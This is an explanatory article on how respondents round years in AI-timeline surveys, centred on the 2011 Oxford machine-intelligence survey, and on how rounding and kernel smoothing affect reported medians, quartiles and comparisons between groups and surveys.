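# Rounded years in AI timeline surveys, and how smoothing changes the median

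## The 2011 Oxford survey and how timeline answers are summarised

A timeline survey asks people when a future event will happen. In surveys about artificial intelligence, the event is usually the arrival of machines that match humans across most mental work, and the respondents are AI researchers, conference-goers or other people interested in the subject. Nobody can name the date exactly, so most people give a round year such as 2040, 2050 or 2100, and the answers cluster on a few values with gaps between them. Anyone reporting a typical answer has to decide how literally to take those round years.

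Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) noticed rounding in the answers to their early, very small survey and tried to smooth it away, which makes the survey a useful example. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on intelligence over a long weekend in January 2011 and devoted Sunday the 16th to the future of machine intelligence. Participants received a two-page form. *Machine Intelligence Survey* reports 35 completed forms and a response rate of about 41%, which implies that about 85 people could have answered.

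The form defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. They then wrote the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. They could also write "never". This is a fixed-probabilities question, because the form gives the probability and the respondent fills in the year. In a fixed-years question, the form gives the year and the respondent fills in the probability.

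### The answers

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest (besides "never") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. The quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along. (The summary in AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, by a research group that collects surveys of this kind, has 2015 as the first quartile of the 10% years. That is the earliest answer; the quartile is 2020.)

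Every figure in the 50% and 90% rows ends in zero. The only exceptions in the table are 2015 and 2028 in the 10% row, where the dates are closest. Respondents may not have written 2028 at all, because the median of an even number of answers is the midpoint of the middle two, and 2026 and 2030 would produce it. Respondents evidently rounded the calendar date and not the horizon (the number of years between the survey and the forecast date), since 2050 was 39 years away in January 2011.

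Other surveys from the same period also have round years as medians. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists medians of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and a median of 2085 for a 2005 survey of 26 people.

Medians suit these answers better than means. A respondent who wrote 3050 instead of 2080 would have raised the mean of 33 answers by 29 years but left the median unchanged, since both years lie above it. "Never" has no numerical value, so a mean has to leave it out, whereas a median can treat it as later than any year. Two of the 35 respondents implied that HLMI is impossible. Three more put its eventual chance between 50% and 90%, so they had a 50% year but no 90% year. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state whether the "never" answers counted towards the medians. For the 50% year it probably makes no difference. Including the two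 sceptics would make the median the 18th of 35 answers instead of the 17th of 33, and neighbouring answers are often identical when many people have written the same round year.

The median of 2050 is weak evidence, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged. They called the exercise "an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and listed its weaknesses: few responses, visiting groups whose members presumably shared views, a simple design and a limited questionnaire. Writing as Anders3 (2011), Sandberg announced the results that April in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, and added that such a small study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

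Eight of the respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in fields ranging from literature to business. AI Impacts thinks they probably expected AI sooner than comparable experts would, because people who attend a conference on the impact of AI tend to think the impact is near. Selection problems are common in surveys of this type. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation that reviewed them, found that most drew on people outside AI science, on HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or on people not chosen by an objective criterion.

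Even without these problems, chance would make the figure imprecise. If 33 respondents were a random sample of some larger group, the usual 95% interval for that group's median would run from about the 11th earliest answer to the 23rd. Both answers lie between the quartiles, so the published figures show only that the interval falls somewhere between 2040 and 2080.

### From a list of years to a curve

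Sandberg and Bostrom also plotted the empirical distribution function of the 50% years as blue dots. For each year, this function gives the share of respondents who named that year or an earlier one. It starts at 0%, never falls, and ends at 100% if every respondent named a year.

Take eleven invented respondents. One answers 2030, one 2035, three 2040, three 2050, and the last three 2060, 2080 and 2100.

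| Year | Answers at that year | Share at that year or earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 9% |
| 2035 | 1 | 18% |
| 2040 | 3 | 45% |
| 2050 | 3 | 73% |
| 2060 | 1 | 82% |
| 2080 | 1 | 91% |
| 2100 | 1 | 100% |

The function is flat between the listed years. It stays at 45% from 2040 through 2049, then jumps to 73% in 2050 because three identical answers form a heap there. R Documentation's *ecdf*, the manual page for the command that computes such functions in the statistics language R, gives the height of a step as i/n when i of the n answers are tied at that value. The median is the first year the function reaches 50%, here 2050, and the quartiles are the first years it reaches 25% and 75%, here 2040 and 2060.

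The same reading works in reverse for the 2011 survey. Its function was zero until 2030, had reached at least a quarter by 2040 and at least half by 2050, and did not reach three quarters until 2080. The last quarter of the answers runs from 2080 to 3050.

The figure shows a smoothed distribution along with the dots. Gaussian kernel smoothing replaces each answer with a normal curve, called a kernel, centred on the year the respondent wrote. Averaging these curves gives a smooth distribution instead of a stepped one. The bandwidth, σ, is the standard deviation of each curve, so a larger σ spreads each answer over more years. Sandberg and Bostrom set σ to 10 years.

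In the raw function, a person who answered 2050 counts as 0 respondents through 2049 and as 1 from 2050 on. After smoothing with σ = 10, the same person counts as 0.16 of a respondent by 2040, 0.5 by 2050 and 0.84 by 2060. The caption gives the respondents' typical rounding to decades as the reason for this width, but it doesn't explain why such rounding should call for a standard deviation of 10 years rather than, say, 3 or 5.

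Sandberg and Bostrom had handled tied answers differently in their 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, which asked participants at another Oxford conference fixed-years questions about the chance of various disasters before 2100. They plotted each answer as a grey dot, moved the dots slightly apart so that identical answers did not hide each other, and marked the median with a bar. Moving the dots changed only the plot, whereas smoothing with a kernel produces a new distribution, whose median may differ from that of the original answers.

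Sandberg and Bostrom never printed the smoothed median, which is the year in which the smooth curve crosses 50%. Their published 2050 is the raw median, the middle answer with no smoothing, so the smoothing changed the graph but not the headline number. The blog announcement repeats 2050 without mentioning kernels. Readers can only estimate the smoothed median by eye, because the report doesn't include the individual answers needed to calculate it.

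### Spread of opinion and probability of the event

The curve shows, for each year, the percentage of respondents who gave HLMI at least even odds of existing by then. A height of 25% at 2040 means that a quarter of them thought HLMI was at least 50% likely to exist by 2040. It does not mean that they gave HLMI a 25% chance by then, individually or on average. The curve is easy to misread this way because a chart of the chance that HLMI exists by each date would also have years along the bottom and percentages up the side.

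The raw curve is at zero in 2028 because no respondent gave a 50% year before 2030. But 2028 is the median of the 10% years, so about half of the respondents who named years thought there was at least a 10% chance of HLMI by then. The average of their probabilities for 2028 must therefore be at least about 5%.

Smoothing puts a bell curve around each answer to allow for vagueness in what a respondent meant by a year such as "2050". Although the bell resembles one person's uncertainty about the future, it is several times narrower than the uncertainty respondents reported, so the smoothed curve is still not a forecast. A bell with σ = 10 centred on 2050 reaches a cumulative probability of 10% in 2037 and 90% in 2063, while the respondents' median years for those two levels were 2028 and 2150.

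Economists have argued for decades over the same confusion, in which people treat disagreement among inflation forecasters as a measure of how unsure the forecasters are. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros 1992, reprinted from a 1987 article) sets out the objection with four small diagrams of three imaginary forecasters. Their central guesses can lie close together or far apart, and in either case each forecaster can be confident or unsure. In a timeline survey, three people might all name 2050 as their 50% year, making the distribution function of their answers a single vertical step, even though each thinks 2030 and 2150 are both quite possible.

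For forecasters who report a full probability distribution, the relation between the two quantities is exact. Let forecaster i have a distribution with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, and pool the N distributions by averaging them. As *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) sets out for the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, the variance of the pooled distribution is

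$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-\bar m)^2 ,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the means. The first term is the average uncertainty of individuals and the second is their disagreement. A plot of central guesses contains information about the second term only.

Individual uncertainty, the missing term, can be far larger than disagreement. In the inflation survey behind *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), it makes up nine tenths of the total when inflation is at its target. Disagreement also doesn't reliably track individual uncertainty. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve compared the two in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2013 and found essentially no correlation (*What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2015). Engelberg, Manski and Williams even suggested in *Comparing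 the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2006) that such surveys stop asking for single-number forecasts, which "reveal nothing about the uncertainty that forecasters feel".

None of these proportions carries over to AI timelines, where the horizons are far longer. The formula does not carry over neatly either, because a 50% year is the median of a person's distribution, not the mean, and someone who gives a 20% chance of "never" has no finite mean or variance to put into it. The distinction still applies, and one chart can show both sides of it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) has such a chart for the 2023 answers to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a much larger survey of AI researchers. A line shows the pooled probability of full automation, and a shaded band shows the middle half of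 the respondents. At 2048 the line is at 20%, while the band runs from 1% to 60%.

The 2011 survey's medians give three points on a curve of probability against year: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. The smoothed curve of 50% years, by contrast, shows how respondents' answers varied at the 50% level alone.

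## Why people answer in round years

A respondent may write 2050 for several reasons. She may be so unsure of the date that choosing between 2047 and 2052 seems pointless. She may be able to work out a better answer but not want to take the time. She may have 2047 in mind but write 2050 because she doesn't want readers to think her estimate is that precise. Or she may never have thought about the date more finely than "around the middle of the century", in which case she didn't round a more exact year to get 2050.

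Survey researchers call the effort-saving explanation satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an answer that is good enough. The psychologist Jon Krosnick brought the idea to surveys in 1991 with a rule of thumb, which Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, write as

$$P_{\text{satisficing}} = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \cdot a_3(\text{motivation})} .$$

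The a's are weights. People take shortcuts more often when the question is hard, and less often when they are able or keen.

The explanations for rounding imply different patterns in timeline answers. If people round because they are uncertain, the rounding unit (the spacing of the values a respondent rounds to, such as 5 or 10 years) should grow with the horizon. People whose 10% and 90% years are far apart should also give rounder 50% years than people whose years are close together. If people round to save effort, those who hurry should round more, and a reward for accuracy should make them round less. If they round for the reader's sake, telling them that somebody will calculate a median from their exact answers should reduce rounding. Rewards and explanations would do little for a person whose belief is itself coarse. She has no exact year in mind, so she would have to make one up if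 pressed, and later analysis could not recover one.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because each would lead to rounder answers for later dates. A distant date is more uncertain than a near one and harder to work out, and its exact year matters less to the reader. The figures from the 2011 Oxford survey do get rounder with distance, and the five published 90% years are all multiples of fifty. If respondents had rounded to tens with no preference for fifties, the chance of five independent figures all being multiples of fifty would be about 1 in 3,000. Respondents therefore probably used a coarser unit for later dates, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

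Separating the possible reasons for rounding requires experiments. The relevant experiments concern inflation forecasts, household finances, memory for dates and the length of office jobs. Applying their results to AI timelines is an inference, and it is weakest where the tasks differ most. A timeline respondent looks decades ahead, usually answers once and gets no feedback.

### Uncertainty and difficulty in the laboratory

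Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013), in *Uncertainty causes rounding*, varied the difficulty of a colour-detection task to test whether uncertainty makes people round their answers. They then fitted a statistical model linking uncertainty to rounding. Greater difficulty went with a wider spread in participants' beliefs, and a wider spread went with more rounding.

But a harder task both makes the answer less certain and takes more work. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026) make this objection in *Rounding Up* and try to vary the two separately. Their data are 17,328 forecasting decisions by 293 people at two North American universities. Participants sat in groups of seven and forecast inflation in a simulated economy, one and two periods ahead, over two runs of 30 periods each. A perfect forecast earned the maximum payment, and each percentage point of error halved it. Participants also gave a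 range around every forecast. A narrow range paid more than a wide one but nothing if inflation fell outside it, so its width is a fair measure of how unsure they were.

Participants entered forecasts in whole basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and McMahon and colleagues counted multiples of ten as round. About half of the forecasts were round, compared with the tenth expected if the last digit were random. Rounding was also 3 to 5 percentage points more common when a participant's range was one standard deviation wider than usual for them.

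The experimenters varied how predictable inflation was by randomly assigning economies to calmer or more volatile sequences of shocks. They varied how hard it was to form an answer by changing what the simulated central bank published. Some participants saw its point forecast for the next five periods, some saw a probability range, some saw both and some saw neither.

Participants in the volatile economies rounded 9 or 10 percentage points more often in the first run, but only about 3 points more often in the second, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Single large shocks raised rounding by roughly 5 to 7 points in both runs, so practice didn't reduce this effect. The next table compares the central bank's other policies with publishing a point forecast alone.

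| What participants saw | Change in uncertainty, one period ahead (standard deviations) | Extra rounding, one period ahead (points) | Extra rounding, two periods ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.24 | +9 | +13 |
| Point forecast and range | +0.42 | +5 | +7 |
| Range only | +0.83 | +15 | +23 |

In the middle row, people who saw a point forecast with a range around it were less certain than people who saw nothing, yet they rounded less. Neither of their two rounding figures differs from zero at the 5% level. Rounding therefore depends on something besides how unsure people are. McMahon and colleagues think the other factor is mental effort, which a ready-made figure reduces. A simpler possibility is that somebody who sees a forecast of 23 writes 23 or 24, and forecasts are seldom round numbers. The central bank would then have reduced rounding by giving people an unround number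 to copy, whether or not the task felt easier.

They also estimated how much each of the two causes contributed, using Shapley decomposition, which averages over the order in which the causes enter the calculation. The difficulty of forming an answer accounted for 58–69% of explained rounding one period ahead and 75–86% two periods ahead, depending on how they measured volatility. (Their chart has 61% where the text has 58%.) These percentages are shares of only the rise in rounding that the two manipulations account for, which is a small part of the whole. What the central bank published, together with time effects, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether a forecast was round, so participants mostly rounded for reasons that the experiment didn't vary.

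If the result carries over to timeline surveys, respondents should round heavily, since they resemble the participants who saw nothing. People who can copy a famous forecast, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2029, would be the exception.

### Does more effort mean less rounding?

The laboratory participants lost money by rounding. Their round forecasts missed by about 9 basis points more than their other forecasts, and part of the gap remained after McMahon and colleagues allowed for uncertainty. Paying people for accuracy doesn't eliminate rounding, but the experiment can't show how much it reduces rounding because every participant was paid.

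Practice seems to reduce rounding. In the New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations, the same people answer the same inflation question every month for up to a year. Among newcomers, 45% gave a multiple of 5%, and after ten months about 30% did. Newcomers and veterans answer in the same months, so changes in the economy can't account for the drop. Rounding also fell with education, from 52% among people with a high school diploma or less to 27% among college graduates. Most respondents to timeline surveys are answering for the first time, when rounding is most common, but they also tend to be highly educated.

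Questions about money provide the best evidence for satisficing, partly because a true figure exists. Gideon and colleagues compare mortgage balances from a household survey with balances from credit records. Only the survey balances cluster at round numbers, so the rounding must happen when people report them. They also scored the roundness of answers from 0, for no trailing zeros, to 1, for only zeros after the first digit. About half of the answers they took from the 2013 Survey of Consumer Finances scored 1. On questions that records could settle, such as the size of a mortgage, people who often consulted their records scored 0.15 lower than people who never did. The difference was only 0.03 on questions that no record settles, such as the value of a home.

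In a second survey, conducted online with 490 people, those who spent longer on a question rounded less. People with better memories also rounded slightly less, but scores on a test of quantitative reasoning had no measurable relation to rounding.

No record shows when HLMI will arrive. Asking timeline respondents to try harder might therefore change little, because effort seems to help most when there is an exact answer to find.

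The evidence that satisficing explains round answers is weaker outside finance. Holbrook, Anand and colleagues (2014), in *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys*, tested this explanation in four studies covering five kinds of question, including how old people were when an event happened. If satisficing were the cause, round answers should be most common among less able or less motivated people, on difficult questions and late in a long questionnaire. They found little evidence of this pattern for most kinds of question. For some, round answers may even have come from more careful thought and given better data.

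### What people say about their own rounding

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has asked people why they round. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, proposed the question for the July 2024 wave of its household survey. Households first divided 100% among a list of possible inflation rates for the next twelve months. Those who had used at least one multiple of five then chose one main reason from a list. There were 2,174 answers. The last column gives the width (standard deviation) of these households' distributions compared with the average.

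| Main reason for rounding | Share of households | Uncertainty compared with average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The round values are my actual expectations | 41% | −0.18 |
| Wanted to simplify the answer | 24% | +0.13 |
| Was uncertain about the answer | 14% | +0.02 |
| Wanted to save time | 7% | −0.01 |
| Another reason | 4% | +0.19 |
| Unfamiliar with probability | 4% | +0.40 |
| Would have preferred not to answer | 4% | +0.24 |
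| Unfamiliar with inflation | 3% | +0.30 |

Only one household in seven said it rounded because it was uncertain, and those households were no less certain than the others that rounded. But rounding was associated with uncertainty in the same data. Households whose single best forecast of inflation was a multiple of 5% had distributions about 0.9 percentage points wider than those of other similar households, a large difference given that the average standard deviation was 1.64 points.

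The findings are compatible because the correlation compares people who round with people who don't, while the reasons come only from people who round. Suppose that 100 people are confident and 100 are unsure, and that 40 of the confident and 80 of the unsure give round answers. Rounding is then correlated with uncertainty. If 15% of the rounders in each group name uncertainty as their reason, 6 confident people and 12 unsure people do so. Unsure people are then two thirds of the rounders who name uncertainty and two thirds of those who name something else, so comparing rounders by their reasons would show no difference in how many are unsure.

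People also had to choose one reason for giving round answers, even though several might apply. Someone who was unsure may well have wanted to simplify too. Someone with only a vague idea of future inflation could truthfully say that the round values were her actual expectations, since she had no others. People unfamiliar with probability or inflation, who gave the widest distributions, could choose that more specific reason instead of "uncertain".

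The households were explaining why they rounded their probabilities. Nearly all of them did so, with 92% using only multiples of five, and when almost everyone rounds, rounding is little evidence about any one person. Only 11% gave a single best forecast that was a multiple of five. A 50% year is more like that forecast, while rounded probabilities matter for fixed-years questions, which ask for a probability.

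Dovern (2026) has registered a randomised trial, under the same title as the paper with Glas, to test whether making people less certain would make them round more, which a correlation can't show. The main study would ask about 2,600 households for an inflation forecast, show most of them either past inflation or the disagreement among professional forecasters, and then ask again. It would measure whether people switch to or from whole numbers and multiples of five. Fieldwork was due to end in February 2026, but the registry entry still lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results.

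Dovern and Glas cite earlier work in which professional forecasters who rounded reported less uncertainty than those who didn't, the opposite of the pattern among non-professionals. One proposed reason is that round forecasts come from personal judgement, and that forecasters who rely on judgement are overconfident. AI researchers are experts in the technology but rarely in forecasting dates, so they could resemble either group. A round year is therefore poor evidence of how unsure a researcher is.

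### Round beliefs or round answers?

Respondents to the German survey most often said that their round numbers were what they really expected. Dovern and Glas compare this with a study of people's stated chances of developing dementia, where 49% gave the same answer. Taken literally, these shares would make coarse belief the most common cause of rounding. They may be too high, because this is also the most flattering answer, while most of the others involve admitting to ignorance, doubt or haste. People who rounded without noticing would probably choose this answer too.

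If people hold round beliefs, the round numbers should persist when they answer in another format. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, ran two experiments with 1,805 people in Japan. In the first, participants looked at nine pictures for five seconds each and estimated how many dots each contained, from 0 to 1,000. Those who typed a number gave a multiple of 100 for 5.5 of the nine pictures on average. In the six groups that marked a point on a scale instead, the average was between 0.6 and 1.2. The difference was similar in the second experiment, which asked about facts such as the height of Mont Blanc.

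This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people round when they turn an estimate into digits. Someone who firmly believes there are 300 dots will seldom land on exactly 300 with a mouse, so answers on the scale would be scattered even if people's beliefs were round numbers. Estimates from the scales were also no more accurate overall than typed ones. A timeline survey with a slider would probably produce much smaller heaps, but the extra digits might reflect where people's hands stopped more than what they thought.

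### Rounding for the listener

People round even when they know the exact answer. *The Preference for Approximation* (Solt, Cummins and Palmović, 2017) describes experiments in which Jean-Baptiste Van der Henst and colleagues asked strangers the time. If nobody rounded, about a fifth of the replies would have been multiples of five minutes. The actual share was 98% among people with analogue watches and 66% among people with digital ones. Uncertainty and laziness don't easily explain the digital figure, because a digital watch shows the exact minute and turning 3:08 into "ten past three" takes more work than reading it out.

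Van der Henst and colleagues think people round the time to make things easier for the listener, who rarely needs the exact minute. Fewer people rounded when the person asking claimed to be setting his watch or to have an appointment in a few minutes.

In two experiments, Solt and colleagues found that round clock times were easier to remember and to calculate with. In one, 34 German speakers saw lists of three to five train departure times and then had to say whether a given time had been on the list. The other involved arithmetic with clock times.

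People also round numbers for social reasons. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* lists not wanting to seem pedantic and not wanting to commit to a precise value. In a timeline survey, both could lead a researcher to write 2050 to avoid having to explain why they chose 2047 and not 2046.

Unlike people asked the time by a stranger at a station, survey respondents don't see who will read their answers and seldom know how those answers will be used. The watch experiments suggest that telling them would reduce rounding, but only if they have a more exact year in mind, as people with watches had a more exact time. Someone guessing when machines will match humans at nearly everything may not have a more exact year in mind.

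### Dates and durations

People round lengths of time to numbers that don't always look round. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn (1990) asked people how many days ago events in their lives had happened. Answers clustered on numbers such as 7, 14, 30 and 60 because people were answering in days but thinking in weeks and months. They also rounded more for events further in the past, which McMahon and colleagues attribute more to the strain on memory than to doubt about the event.

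The values people favour are further apart at greater distances from the present, so more values round down than up. Suppose people reporting how long ago an event happened choose the nearest of 21, 30 and 60 days. The four values from 26 to 29 round up to 30, and the fourteen from 31 to 44 round down to it. Huttenlocher and colleagues give this as one reason why people report events as more recent than they were.

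Estimates of future waits could have the same bias. If people choose among 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 years, they would round waits of 41 to 49 years up to 50, and waits of 51 to 74 years down to 50. Reported waits would then tend to be too short, unless few respondents had the longer waits in mind.

Research on how people estimate future durations mostly concerns much shorter ones than AI timelines. In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) had 40 students plan six small office jobs, such as delivering letters or proofreading three pages, and then do them. The students could use any unit they liked. Of their 160 estimates, 73% were round, and about half of all the estimates were exactly five or ten minutes. For jobs that took three or four minutes, at least 90% of the students gave estimates that were too long, since the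 nearest popular value was five.

A second experiment tested 40 new students on jobs of 20 to 40 minutes, and 83% of them gave values such as 10, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes. Forsyth and Burt had expected people to switch to coarser units for longer jobs, and they doubted that anyone would estimate the time to read a 300-page manuscript in multiples of five minutes.

Longer times are not always reported in rounder numbers, though. Shape of Code, a blog on software-engineering data, looked at the times programmers reported for finished tasks. About 90% fell on a quarter-hour when the estimate had been a few hours, but only 80% did when it had been 7 or 14 hours. These were records of past work, and if a computer calculated some of the times from when a form was submitted, that alone would make them less round.

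Forsyth and Burt attribute rounding mainly to coarse beliefs. People know roughly how long a kind of task takes, say "about ten minutes" to fetch milk from the shop, and they reuse that figure the next time. This explanation can't be quite right for AI timelines, because nobody has seen HLMI arrive. A researcher might instead borrow a figure from other technologies or from colleagues, and such figures tend to be round already.

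### Calendar years and elapsed years

Which numbers count as round depends on the units people think in. Solt and colleagues take this idea from the linguist Manfred Krifka, who holds that people report measurements on a coarser or finer scale depending on the occasion. The usual scales go up in tens or hundreds, or in halves and doubles of those, but some subjects have their own scales. On a clock, 45 minutes is rounder than 40 because it falls on a quarter hour, although 40 is rounder in ordinary counting.

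People asked "In what year?" tend to choose round calendar years. These are mainly decades, with half-decades such as 2035 for finer answers and half-centuries for coarser ones. Because 2050 is a multiple of 5, 10 and 50, while 2040 is a multiple of only the first two, 2050 should attract more answers than its neighbours even if nobody has a particular reason to expect HLMI then. People asked "In how many years?" tend to choose round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50, which usually produce calendar years that aren't round when the analyst adds them to the date of the survey.

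| Year of survey | "10 years" | "20 years" | "50 years" | Wait until 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2021 | 2031 | 2061 | 39 years |
| 2016 | 2026 | 2036 | 2066 | 34 years |
| 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2070 | 30 years |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2043 | 2073 | 27 years |

Round calendar years and round numbers of years from the survey date coincide only when the survey takes place in a round year. In 2020, asking for a calendar year or for a number of years would have led to answers such as 2030 and 2040. In 2023, a heap of answers at 2043 would have meant "20 years", and an analyst who looked only for years ending in zero would have missed it. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks for a number of years, so its answers heap at round numbers of years from the survey date.

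The wording of the question can also change an individual's answer. Someone in 2023 who thinks of HLMI as arriving around 2050 writes 2050 when asked for a year. When asked for a number of years, she has to subtract, gets 27, and may well write 25 or 30, which become 2048 and 2053. Someone in 2011 who thought HLMI was about 20 years away had to add when asked for a year, and probably rounded 2031 to 2030.

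The Oxford respondents, who had to give a calendar year, either thought in calendar years from the start or converted a number of years to a date and then rounded again. A survey could test this by randomly assigning half of its respondents to give a calendar year and the other half to give a number of years. If people have a date like 2050 in mind and report it faithfully, some of those asked in 2011 for a number of years should have said 39, whereas if they round as they answer, they should have said 40.

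Whether people round the number of years or the calendar year matters most when a survey asks the same people again. Someone who answers "20 years" in both 2011 and 2016 has moved their forecast for HLMI from 2031 to 2036, while someone who answers "2050" both times has shortened theirs from 39 years away to 34. In either case, the apparent change may only come from repeating a round number.

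## What round answers do to the distribution and its median

Sandberg and Bostrom published the quartiles of the 50% years but not the individual answers, so nobody can use the survey itself to test what happens when a few people change their answers. This example instead uses 21 invented answers: three of 2030, six of 2040, four of 2050, two of 2060, two of 2080, three of 2100 and one of 3050. They have the same earliest answer, quartiles, median and latest answer as the 2011 survey, but many other sets would too, and the actual answers may well have included years such as 2045.

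| Year | Answers | Share before that year | Share at that year or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 0% | 14% |
| 2040 | 6 | 14% | 43% |
| 2050 | 4 | 43% | 62% |
| 2060 | 2 | 62% | 71% |
| 2080 | 2 | 71% | 81% |
| 2100 | 3 | 81% | 95% |
| 3050 | 1 | 95% | 100% |

The last column is the empirical distribution function. The median is the eleventh answer, 2050.

Suppose all 21 people had a more exact year in mind and rounded it to the nearest decade, with years ending in 5 going up. The nine who answered 2030 or 2040 then expected HLMI before 2045, and the other twelve expected it in 2045 or later. The function therefore gives the exact share before 2045, even though nobody answered 2045. It is least reliable at the round years. For example, the true share at 2050 could be anything from 43% to 62%, depending on how many of the four people who answered 2050 had a slightly later year in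 mind.

Rounding can also create misleading gaps. Nobody in the example answers 2070, but people who round distant dates to the nearest 50 years would leave a gap there even if many of them were thinking of the 2070s. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that respondents fall into two camps, one expecting HLMI around mid-century and the other towards 2100.

Rounding also affects statistical tests. Trumbo and Suess, in *Classroom Simulation* (2014), drew 10,000 samples of 100 numbers from a bell curve and tested whether each sample looked bell-shaped. The test rejected 5% of the samples, the share expected by chance. After they rounded the same numbers to integers, it rejected 27%, although the rounding unit was only a third of the curve's standard deviation.

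### A median that sticks and jumps

If one person in the example changes their answer from 2050 to 2040, ten answers are 2040 or earlier, and the median, which is the eleventh answer, is still 2050. If a second person does the same, the median drops to 2040. Together, the two changes lower the mean by less than a year and the median by ten years. Raising the median to 2060 takes three people switching from 2050 to 2060.

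Changes elsewhere may not affect the median. If the eight people with later answers all switched to "never", and the nine with earlier answers all switched to 2012, the median would still be 2050. One reason to use a median is that extreme answers don't move it. Without rounding, though, the answers near the middle would probably be only a few years apart, and small changes of opinion would move the median by small amounts.

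The same thing happens when everybody's opinion moves together. Suppose the four people who wrote 2050 were thinking of 2046, 2047, 2050 and 2053, which makes the median belief 2047. If all 21 people come to expect HLMI two years sooner, only one of the four falls below 2045, and the reported median is still 2050. If the shift is three years, two fall below 2045 and the reported median becomes 2040. It then stays at 2040 until the shift reaches thirteen years.

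Quartiles jump further where the heaps are further apart. If one person changes 2080 to 2060, the third quartile falls by twenty years.

With an even number of answers, the median can fall between the round years where answers cluster. AI Impacts lists a median 50% year of 2048 for people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. That could be a year someone gave, but it could equally be the average of 2045 and 2050, which is 2047.5, rounded up.

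### "By 2050" or "before 2050"

In the example, 13 of the 21 people (62%) gave a 50% year of 2050 or earlier, and 9 (43%) gave one before 2050. A journalist could accurately report either that most respondents think HLMI is more likely than not by 2050, or that most don't think so before 2050. The published quartiles of the 2011 survey allow the same two reports, since at least half of the respondents who named years gave 2050 or earlier, and between a quarter and a half gave a year before 2050.

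The Oxford form asked "by what year", so "by 2050" is closer to what people agreed to. Counting every answer of 2050 this way still overstates the share if some people rounded down from a later year, such as 2053. Four people answered 2050. If their unrounded estimates are spread evenly around that year, about two fall on each side, and the best estimate of the share is 11 of 21, or 52%. A cut-off at 2045 avoids the problem for people who round to decades, but not for those who round to the nearest five years, because their answers also cluster at 2045.

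A later check on AI forecasts shows how much a cut-off near a heap can matter. The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would be until AI could do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song good enough for the American top forty. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the median answers with what AI had achieved by February 2023. Allowing for the survey's definition of "feasible", it treated a forecast as due if it fell within 5.5 years of the survey.

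Eight tasks had a median 50% date inside that limit, and four of those dates were exactly five years. With a limit just under five years, only three tasks would have been due. The number of tasks with a median 10% date inside the limit would have dropped from 28 to 15.

The heap at five years also affects the post's Brier score, a measure of accuracy in which 0 is perfect and higher is worse. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.25 if every date had been 1.2 times as far away, and 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away. Most of the increase occurs by 1.2 because multiplying by 1.2 moves five of the eight 50% dates past the limit, including all four at exactly five years. Multiplying by 1.5 moves only two more past it.

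### Comparing groups, questions and years

If people round their answers to the nearest decade, the gap between two groups' reported medians can be off by up to nine years. AI Impacts lists a 50% median of 2040 for 72 people at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, 2040 for 29 leading AI researchers and 2050 for 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. With that rounding, the first two groups' median beliefs could be as far apart as 2035 and 2044. Those of the leading researchers and the Greek members could be one year apart (2044 and 2045) or nineteen (2035 and 2054). Medians from groups this small also vary by chance, so the ten-year gap is weak evidence that the researchers and the Greek members disagree.

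Rounding causes the same problem when surveys are repeated. Suppose the true median moves three years earlier between two surveys and everyone rounds to decades. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere within a decade, the reported median has a 70% chance of staying the same and a 30% chance of falling by ten years, so the reported change is correct on average, although no single comparison shows a three-year change.

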